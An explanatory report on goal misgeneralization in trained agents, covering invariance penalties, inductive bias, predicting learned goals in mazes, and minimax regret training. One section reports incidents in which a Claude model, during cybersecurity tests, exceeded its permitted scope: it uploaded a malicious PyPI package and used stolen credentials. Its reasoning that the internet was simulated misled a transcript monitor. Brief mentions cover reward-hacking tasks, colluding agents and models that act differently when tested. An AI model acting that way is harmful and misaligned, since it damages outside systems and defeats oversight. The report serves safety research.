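A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. Every fully capable agent then learns to reproduce those mistakes, but this failure comes from a wrongly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

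In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This omits the important condition about indifference. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A method that in fact produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would still count as indifferent if the developers could not exclude the other outcome. The theorem rules out certainty for developers in that position. It does not give a probability of failure, and it does not apply if the developers have good grounds for thinking that their method leads to honest agents.

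It is hard to say what such grounds would look like. The paper gives only one example of a strategy that is not indifferent, a method that keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold. This would not help with honesty, because the honest agent and the evaluation simulator do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to give feedback based on more than behaviour.

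If "secure" means "guarantee", the pessimist's conclusion looks right whenever the training data leave an exact tie. But developers would be satisfied with a method that nearly always works.

### Training is not really indifferent

The main reply to the pessimist is that a training run always produces one solution, even when many fit the data equally well. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. A new objective might change that bias, and therefore the solution, without adding any information about the intended goal.

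Langosco and colleagues largely agree that this is where the outcome is decided. Proxies are common in any complex environment, so in their view goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm lead it to a proxy. Several of their results suggest that these biases are strong:

- The wrong goals in their experiments were consistent across training runs with different random starting points. If training picked at random among the goals that fit, some of the CoinRun agents should have ended up chasing the coin.
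- They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.
- The acting part of the CoinRun agent and its critic learned different proxies, which the researchers put down to different inductive biases. Both learned from the same levels and the same rewards, so this is fairly direct evidence that what gets learned depends on more than the data.

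This supports the reply, since it shows that real training clearly favours some goals over others. Unfortunately, in these experiments it mostly favours the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, because a proxy often depends on simpler features than the intended goal or offers more frequent signs of progress. For instance, keys come up more often than opened chests.

The bias can even outweigh contrary evidence in the data. In one maze experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

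A developer who wants to fix goal misgeneralization by changing the agent's bias also has to know which way to change it. When the agent chose the yellow gem, it generalized well if its developers wanted it to collect yellow things and misgeneralized if they wanted it to collect lines, but its bias was the same in both cases.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the values of the true cause are so small that a model has to multiply them by a million to get the answer, while the values of a side effect are so large that a tiny multiplier is enough. When several solutions fit the data, common training methods tend to favor the one with small multipliers, so they pick the side effect. We could reverse this by rescaling the two inputs, without collecting new data, but we would have to know which input was the cause, so we would be supplying the missing information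 ourselves.

### Does the penalty lead to the right solution?

An invariance penalty is meant to avoid this problem by using stability across domains to pick out the right feature, so the developer does not have to name the spurious one. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this idea mathematically. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have one that varies by domain. They assume unlimited examples from each training domain, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure.

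In the simplest case, where everything is linear, the IRM objective leads to the right classifier only if there are more training domains than environmental features. Suppose there are two environmental features, A and B, with equal amounts of noise. In the first domain, A leans towards the correct label by 3 units on average and B by 1. In the second, A leans by 1 and B by 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum leans by 4 in both domains, so a classifier that uses A + B passes the invariance test. It also has a lower training error than one that uses only the stable features, because A + B helps predict the label in training. The objective therefore favours it, and it will do worse in any new domain where A and B lean the wrong way. Adding a third training domain in which A leans by 2 and B by 1 would make this classifier fail the test, because the sum there is 3. But photographs may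 have thousands of environmental features, and developers rarely have that many domains.

The result for more flexible networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to the training domains and uses them everywhere else. In training it is nearly identical to the ideal classifier, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. With 1,000 environmental features, the two classifiers can differ on fewer than one training example in a trillion. But in a domain far enough from the training domains, this classifier behaves almost exactly like one produced by standard training, and if the environmental features reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The researchers show that the same problem affects several alternatives to IRM.

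This resembles the lemma about ambiguous goals, in that the penalty removes some bad solutions but leaves others that are just as acceptable in training. But it too proves only that a bad solution exists, so the reply from inductive bias also works here. Ordinary training may never find such a contrived classifier. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which allows the network to memorize them. On Colored MNIST, the penalty did fairly well with just two domains.

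Kamath and colleagues report a more awkward result, in which the penalty itself selects the worse solution. They again use the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, but now shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. At test, colour again matches only 10% of the time. They compare standard training with the ideal form of IRM and with the practical form, which checks a single multiplier, again with unlimited data.

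| Method | Loss in the two training domains | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical form relies on colour even more than standard training does. Its rule is overconfident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree. These errors cancel out in both training domains, so adjusting the multiplier would not reduce the loss and the penalty is zero. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training domains. In this example, all three rules give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence, so the damage is limited.

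Changing the objective can change which solution training finds on the same data. With one set of numbers, the penalty moved the classifier from colour to shape, but with a slightly different set, it increased the reliance on colour. To predict which will happen, a developer would need to know how reliable the intended rule and the spurious one are. For an agent, that means already having a good idea of what the proxy goal is, and a developer who knew that could probably build levels in which the proxy fails instead.

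## How do learned goals differ from the errors of image classifiers?

A snow-detecting classifier and an agent with a wrong goal may fail for the same reason, but people who build agents aren't bound by the rules of an image benchmark and can gather new data, which makes their problem easier. But a competent agent with a wrong goal is harder to test than a classifier that mislabels a picture, and it can do more damage. Learned goals may also follow regular patterns, which could help or hinder a fix.

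### Developers can add data

Researchers who test domain generalization withhold all data from the test domain. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but few people who build agents have to work that way. The developers of a CoinRun agent can write training levels with the coin in a different place. We can't learn how well this works from the record of robustness algorithms, because those comparisons didn't allow it.

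Developers can also ask people what they want. When an agent chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line, its designers could have said whether they meant it to pursue colour or shape, but no algorithm could have worked that out. So the record of robustness algorithms on image classifiers supports pessimism about applying new algorithms to existing data, but gives much less reason for pessimism about fixes in general.

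This advantage is largest in simple games. Developers have to think of a distinguishing situation before they can add it, and the people they ask for feedback have to be able to judge what the agent did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the supervisors rewarded it. Because their feedback was wrong, the developers had replaced an ambiguous reward with a wrongly specified one. Ngo and colleagues expect evaluation to become harder as AI systems produce long documents, code with possible security flaws, and long-term predictions.

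### More capability can make a wrong goal worse

Image benchmarks usually report average accuracy, which counts every mistake the same and is therefore a poor way to score an agent. Suppose one agent completes 900 out of 1,000 jobs and fails harmlessly at the rest. A more capable agent completes 990, but in one of the others it pursues a wrong goal and does enough damage to cancel the value of 1,000 jobs. The second agent has a higher success rate, but using it is worse than having no agent. Preventing that one disaster would hardly change its success rate, so a benchmark based on averages could miss both the dangerous failure and the value of a fix.

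Ngo and colleagues explain how an improvement in capability could do harm. They consider an agent that plans using two learned components:

- A transition model, *p(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>)*, predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action.
- A reward model, *p(r<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)*, predicts how much reward a state will bring.

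PlaNet, a real agent of this kind, generates many possible action sequences at each step. Its transition model predicts where each sequence would lead, its reward model estimates the total reward, and PlaNet uses these estimates to refine its plan.

If the transition model is poor in a new setting, the agent makes mistakes, and a better transition model should help. But if the reward model has learned to value the wall at the end of a CoinRun level instead of the coin, better predictions about jumps and enemies would get the agent to the wall more reliably. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or even harmful when the goal is wrong.

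This argument is about a simplified agent and comes with no experiment to support it. The CoinRun agent didn't have separate components like these, and Ngo and colleagues treat how far agents without such components plan towards goals at all as an open question. More capability also won't always make matters worse, since in many new situations the proxy goal and the intended goal will still lead to much the same behaviour.

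The distinction does apply more widely, though. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of its environment, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. An agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a better understanding of photographs wouldn't make a husky classifier that relies on snow more harmful in any comparable way.

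This difference makes the outlook for robustness algorithms worse. Even if an algorithm clearly beat standard training on image benchmarks, it might do so by preserving capabilities, so we would still need separate evidence that it affected the goal.

### Learned goals can follow a pattern

A learned goal should affect many of an agent's choices consistently, whereas a mislabelled picture is one wrong answer. If developers could predict which goal a training process would produce, they might be able to change the process before deploying the agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals small maze-solving agents would learn.

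Each agent started at a random place in an 8 × 8 maze that contained a goal object. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step before that, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it hadn't got there. The 12 possible objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108.

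When the maze held only one object, the agents earned the same reward whether they went for its colour, its shape or any object at all. Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned by putting them in mazes with two objects. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on each pair.

The agents might have chosen erratically, since nothing in their training required consistent preferences between objects. To test this, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

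$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Here *V<sub>A</sub>* and *V<sub>B</sub>* are the scores of the two objects. If a cross scores 200 points more than a ring, the agent should choose the cross 76% of the time. If the ring also scores 200 points more than a diamond, the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 91% of the time. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores.

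The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This figure covers almost 300 agents, including others they had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

Among the 108 agents, they found several patterns:

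- **Some features had more influence than others.** Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds.
- **Early goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
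- **Old goals got in the way of new ones.** When an agent had already learned to pursue another red object, training it on a red cross mainly strengthened its preference for red. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change what the agent ended up wanting.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

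Brown and Young also developed a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. An agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method describes its preferences with ten numbers, *w*. It calculates the value of an object as *φ · Sw*, where *φ* records the object's colour and shape. The matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

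The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting *w* to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. When there is only one object, the result is approximately

$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

where *w<sub>0</sub>* is the starting point and *τ<sup>−1</sup>* is the value that the goal object reaches by the end of training. The top of the fraction is how much value the object still has to gain. The rest of the formula divides that gain between its features, with more going to the more salient ones.

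A made-up example shows how this can produce the patterns in the list. Suppose the target value is 2, every feature starts at zero, crosses have a salience of 2, and red and blue each have a salience of 1. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 1.6 and red a value of 0.4. If the next goal is a blue cross, the agent already values it at 1.6, leaving only 0.4 to gain. Training then raises the cross shape to 1.92 and gives blue just 0.08. An agent trained only on the blue cross would have valued blue at 0.4. Red keeps its value of 0.4 because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

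Brown and Young fitted the method to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest. They also tried versions that left something out. The table gives the average prediction error (the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction).

| Version of the method | Error on held-out training histories |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 |
| Ignores the order of the training stages | 0.155 |
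| Ignores the effect of one feature on another | 0.179 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.207 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |

Knowing about earlier stages clearly helped, but their order made little difference on average, although it mattered for some agents. When the researchers fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two, its error was 0.185, about half that of the version that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

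They report that, again leaving out near-ties, the full method picked the object an agent preferred 87.71% of the time on the full set of outcomes, and 79.03% of the time after they removed episodes in which the agent reached neither object. But both figures come from a fit to all the data, so they don't measure how well the method would predict the choices of new agents.

The study gives some reason for optimism, because a developer who can predict a wrong goal has a better chance of avoiding it. But early goals persist, which makes it harder to correct an agent with a new training algorithm at the last stage. The network will have already learned other goals by then, and rewarding the intended goal may leave them in place.

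The predictions also depended on information that entrants in a domain generalization benchmark don't get. Brown and Young chose the method's 57 settings using the choices that other agents had made in the same 276 kinds of test maze. To use the method on a new system, developers would first need to train many similar agents and observe them in situations outside the training distribution. If they could do that, they might also be able to train on those situations.

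This was a toy setting, with one type of maze, one type of network and one learning algorithm. The researchers trained each agent only once and for at most two stages. Their method also assumes that the values of an object's colour and shape add up, which may not be true of more complicated goals. The patterns may not carry over to other simple settings either. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but colour mattered more when Langosco and colleagues offered their agent the yellow gem and the red line.

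It's also unclear how much this regularity distinguishes learned goals from classifier errors. Brown and Young point out that earlier research found a similar preference for shape in image classifiers, and that deep learning systems often rely on whatever feature is easiest to learn. To that extent, their results make the two problems look more alike.

### Checking whether a fix has worked

In the DomainBed comparison, researchers who chose models without using images from the test domain sometimes missed much better ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into a similar problem before it released Claude Mythos 5. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet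 access, but because of a configuration mistake, they did.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of cases.

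These were not straightforward examples of goal misgeneralization. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and it attributes their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. It also suspects that much of the difference between models in a related test comes from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, which would be a problem with the reward itself.

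The case still somewhat resembles the snow-detecting classifier. Many of the training tasks were simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming they were in a simulation whenever they were unsure.

Anthropic's tests before release had found milder forms of both behaviours, but nothing this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built a simulated exercise like this after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates may not mean much, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the test did reveal a large difference between the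 models.

An earlier decision is even closer to the benchmark researchers' problem of choosing a model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early "alignment environments" and one without. These environments included deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

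Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. It later trained a version with a wider range of alignment environments and compared it with the released model in 12 simulated scenarios. The new version had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The version Anthropic originally turned down had fewer of these environments, so it might not have done as well as the new one. Still, Anthropic had to choose between two models using tests that did not include the situations where the difference mattered most.

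Developers can add a missing test once they know about it, and Anthropic has done so, but it expects that other gaps remain. Agents are also difficult to test because, unlike image classifiers, they may notice that they are being tested. In every run of the simulated cybersecurity exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. To find out what a model does when it wrongly believes this, Anthropic would need an extremely realistic test or one that puts real systems at risk.

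Ngo and colleagues worry about systems that understand their situation well enough to misbehave only when they expect nobody to notice. Anthropic reports no attempts by its models to hide what they had done. If a future model did try to hide its actions, even testing it in the right situation might not reveal the problem.

Developers can monitor an agent after its release and may be able to stop it. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like this. But another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, this monitor flagged about half of the actions.

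Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent research firm, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

### An illustrative calculation

We can use some made-up numbers to see how much depends on the comparison with image classifiers. Let *s* be the probability that goal misgeneralization and the classifier failures share a cause. Suppose a new training algorithm, used on the same data as before, has a 5% chance of fixing a wrong goal if they do share a cause and a 40% chance if they don't. Then

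$$P(\text{the fix works}) = 0.05s + 0.40(1 - s)$$

If *s* is 0.9, the fix has an 8.5% chance of working. If *s* is 0.3, the chance rises to 29.5%. So on these numbers, even someone who finds the comparison unconvincing should expect the fix to fail. That conclusion depends heavily on the 40% figure, though. With 70% instead, the chance of success at *s* = 0.3 is just over half.

New data would mainly change the 5%. Even if the two problems have the same cause, developers might fix a wrong goal by adding training situations in which that goal earns less reward than the intended one. The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure does, which is the subject of Ngo and colleagues' argument about capable agents.

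It also leaves out the problem of checking whether a fix worked. Suppose developers test the fix with an audit that passes every fix that works and half of those that don't. A fix that passes would have about a 16% chance of having worked if *s* is 0.9, and about 46% if *s* is 0.3. If the audit instead caught nine out of ten failures, the 16% would rise to 48%, with no change to the training algorithm.

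## Which training algorithms have reduced goal misgeneralization in game-playing agents?

Several methods have reduced goal misgeneralization in simple games, so the weak record of robustness algorithms doesn't mean that every attempt to fix a wrong goal through training will fail. The best evidence is for minimax regret training, which concentrates on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. It can correct an agent even when situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are very rare, but it needs some source of those situations and a correct reward when they occur. The other successful methods also used information that standard training lacks, such as images from the test levels or help from an expert.

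### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

An agent that always runs to the end of a CoinRun level loses very little reward in training if the coin is almost always there. In the few levels where the coin is somewhere else, though, it may earn nothing at all. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use this gap to find the levels that matter. They define regret in a level as the best possible return there minus the return the agent actually earns:

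$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *R* is the reward for the intended goal, *θ* is the level, and *V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ)* is the average return the policy *π* earns in that level.

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, which picks the mix of levels *Λ* where the agent's regret is highest. The agent trains on those levels until its regret there falls, and the adversary then looks for others. The aim is to find the policy that achieves

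$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

As long as the agent ignores the coin, levels with the coin in unexpected places have high regret, so the adversary should keep choosing them. The developers don't need to know what the proxy goal is.

Training on high-regret levels is related to the worst-group methods for classifiers, but regret measures how far the agent's return falls below the best possible return, and this difference is important. If walls cut a mouse off from the cheese it is supposed to reach, its return is zero whatever it does. An adversary that minimizes return will choose this level, although the mouse can't learn anything from it. An adversary that maximizes regret won't choose it, because no policy could do better and the regret is therefore zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized return, about 80% of the levels it stored for one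 maze game were unsolvable in most of their tests. The resulting agents performed badly even in levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal agreed.

### Two theorems about near-optimal agents

In practice, training rarely finds the best policy, so the researchers ask what can go wrong when it finds one that is only close to the best. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and accept any policy whose return is within *ε* of the best. In their first theorem, a fraction *α* of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall more than *C* short of the best return on the intended goal. In the remaining levels, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. At deployment, the fraction of distinguishing levels rises to *β*.

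According to the theorem, if *α* ≤ *ε*, there is a policy *π* that pursues the proxy perfectly at deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \epsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The policy is good enough to pass in training but does badly later. This theorem covers both exact and near ties between the two goals in training, whereas Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous goals requires an exact tie.

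The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within *ε* of the lowest that any policy can achieve, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \epsilon$$

for every mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen.

Suppose we train an agent on 1,000 CoinRun levels, and the coin is away from the end in ten of them (1%). Each coin is worth 1, and an agent counts as near-optimal if its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible average, which is 1.00. An agent that always goes to the end misses those ten coins and averages 0.99, so it counts as near-optimal. If the coin is away from the end in 90% of the levels at deployment, the agent's average return falls to 0.10.

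Under minimax regret, the adversary is free to choose only levels where the coin has been moved. The agent's regret on those levels is 1, fifty times the tolerance of 0.02, so it no longer counts as near-optimal. A near-optimal agent must have a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, so its average return will be at least 0.98 on whatever mix of levels it meets later.

If we raised the share of distinguishing levels in training to 3%, the agent that always goes to the end would lose 0.03 and also fail the average-reward test. But an agent that ignored the coin in only half of those levels would lose 0.015 and pass. So an agent that pursues the proxy some of the time can pass even when the share of distinguishing levels exceeds the tolerance.

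To prove the second theorem, the researchers assume that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, with no regret. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within *ε* of it has a regret of at most *ε* on any mix of levels. If the agent can't see everything, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary is from finding the worst levels.

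Neither theorem accounts for inductive bias. The first shows that ordinary training could settle on a bad policy, but not how likely this is. The second gives a guarantee for policies close to the minimax regret ideal, but actual training methods may not get that close.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze:

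- In Cheese in the Corner, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish that the cheese usually sits on.
- Keys and Chests is a version of the game in which an earlier agent collected too many keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

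The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and each agent was tested on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training used randomly drawn levels. Two regret-based methods also kept a store of up to 4,096 levels for the agent to practise on. Prioritized level replay stored the randomly drawn levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also randomly changed stored levels and kept the results if their regret was high. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

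To calculate regret, both methods need the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried computing it with a program that solves each level exactly, which is possible in a small maze but not in most realistic tasks. They also tried estimating it with the highest return the agent had ever earned in that level.

| Grid world | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Results of the regret-based methods |
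|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most versions did better than ordinary training at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough for ordinary training in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues.

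The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was highly robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. In the two cheese worlds, ordinary training used about 6,100 batches of 256 levels, so at the lowest share it would have included only about 16 distinguishing levels. ACCEL would have drawn roughly the same number at random, but it could store them, make many similar ones, and train on those repeatedly. The improvement seems to come from the training algorithm, since both methods drew on the same source of levels and received the same reward.

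The agents that did badly were mostly still competent. They scored well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they kept reaching the corner or the dish, or carrying spare keys. Even some of the better agents failed to reach the cheese when the researchers moved it to certain positions in a single maze.

Extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference. Runs with the regret-based methods took about twice as long because the agent had to play additional levels to measure its regret. But extending ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps helped at a share of 0.1% and made little difference at lower shares. Most of the regret-based versions did better after only 200 million steps.

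The thresholds of 1% and 10% depend on how the agent's observations are encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the information about the dish's position and one copy of the information about the cheese's position, which makes the dish easier to learn. When they gave it one copy of each, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Inductive bias therefore has a large effect on how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs, and selecting levels by regret can make up for an unfavourable bias.

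### When the estimate of regret is wrong

The failure in Keys and Chests came from estimating the best possible return from the agent's highest return so far. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. In another level, it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary will choose the second level, so the agent won't get practice in the first level, which might have revealed its mistake.

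Abdel Sadek and colleagues think regret was poorly estimated in the distinguishing levels because chests were scarce there, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high return by chance. The poor estimates hurt ACCEL more than level replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to create levels. ACCEL worked well with exact regret, so better estimates would probably help.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. It therefore selects levels by learnability, favouring those that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. Learnability could be a poor substitute for regret when an agent has learned the wrong goal. An agent that always runs past a moved coin never solves that level, so the level would look too hard to be worth practising. No one had studied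 learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization when the minimax regret paper came out.

Another option is to train a second agent and use its score in place of the best possible score. PAIRED (2020) rewards its level generator for the difference between the two agents' scores. But according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the PAIRED agents learned to collude. Even without collusion, two agents with the same inductive bias might learn the same proxy goal. If both run past the coin, their scores will be equal and the estimated regret will be zero.

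Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They report that their new estimate beats the alternatives and that combining it with a better level generator helps most in large environments. They aim to improve generalization overall, so it is still unclear whether the new estimate would stop an agent from hoarding keys. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the original minimax regret experiments.

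### Where the distinguishing levels come from

Minimax regret training can make much better use of a few distinguishing levels, but it can't use levels that neither the training distribution nor the adversary can produce. In the main experiments, the regret-based methods failed when the share of distinguishing levels was zero.

The researchers then gave ACCEL a more powerful set of edits. ACCEL made eleven harmless changes to a level, then a twelfth that moved the cheese to a random place or, in Keys and Chests, randomly chose whether keys or chests would be scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

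A developer who can write an edit that moves the cheese could also put moved cheese into the ordinary training levels. But with an adversary, the developer doesn't have to know that the cheese's position matters. They can write edits that vary everything they know how to vary, and let the adversary find the variations that expose a wrong goal. This should be very useful in a simulator with many adjustable features, but it won't help with a feature that nobody thought to make adjustable.

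The adversary also needs the reward to be correct in unusual situations. In a maze, this is easy because the program can detect when the mouse has reached the cheese. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases, and selecting levels by regret could make such errors worse. Suppose a bug gives 5 points for touching a certain wall in one level out of 10,000. An agent under ordinary training would rarely encounter that level. But an agent that goes for a coin worth 1 point has a measured regret of at least 4 there, so an effective adversary would choose the level repeatedly until the agent learned to touch the wall.

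Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that minimax regret training will improve as AI systems become more capable, since a stronger adversary should be better at finding or creating the rare situations where an agent goes wrong. That seems plausible where the reward is reliable and the simulator can represent those situations. Their experiments, which used one kind of small maze and three known proxy goals, don't test this prediction.

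### Learning several rules and choosing between them

Diversification is another way to handle underdetermined data. A developer trains several models that fit the training data but rely on different features, then uses a little extra information to choose one.

The best-known version is DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They illustrate it with training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. As with the wolves and huskies, a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis gives a network two or more outputs, called heads, and collects unlabelled photographs from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. Training then minimizes

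$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(f_i)$$

*L(f<sub>i</sub>)* is the loss of head *i* on the labelled photographs. The mutual information *I(f<sub>i</sub>, f<sub>j</sub>)* measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled photographs reveal about another's. *D(f<sub>i</sub>)* discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything, and the two *λ*s set the strength of these penalties.

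Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and background. If one head classifies them by animal and the other by background, the heads will agree on 50 and disagree on 50. One head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. If DivDis only rewarded disagreement, the second head could always give the opposite of the first head's answer. DivDis's penalty on mutual information rules this out, because each answer would then reveal the other and the mutual information would be as high as possible.

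To choose a head, someone labels a few of the photographs that the heads disagree about, and one labeled photograph of a cow on sand may be enough. Lee and colleagues say this step needs information that wasn't available in the first step, although they also suggest choosing a head by looking at which part of a training picture each one responds to.

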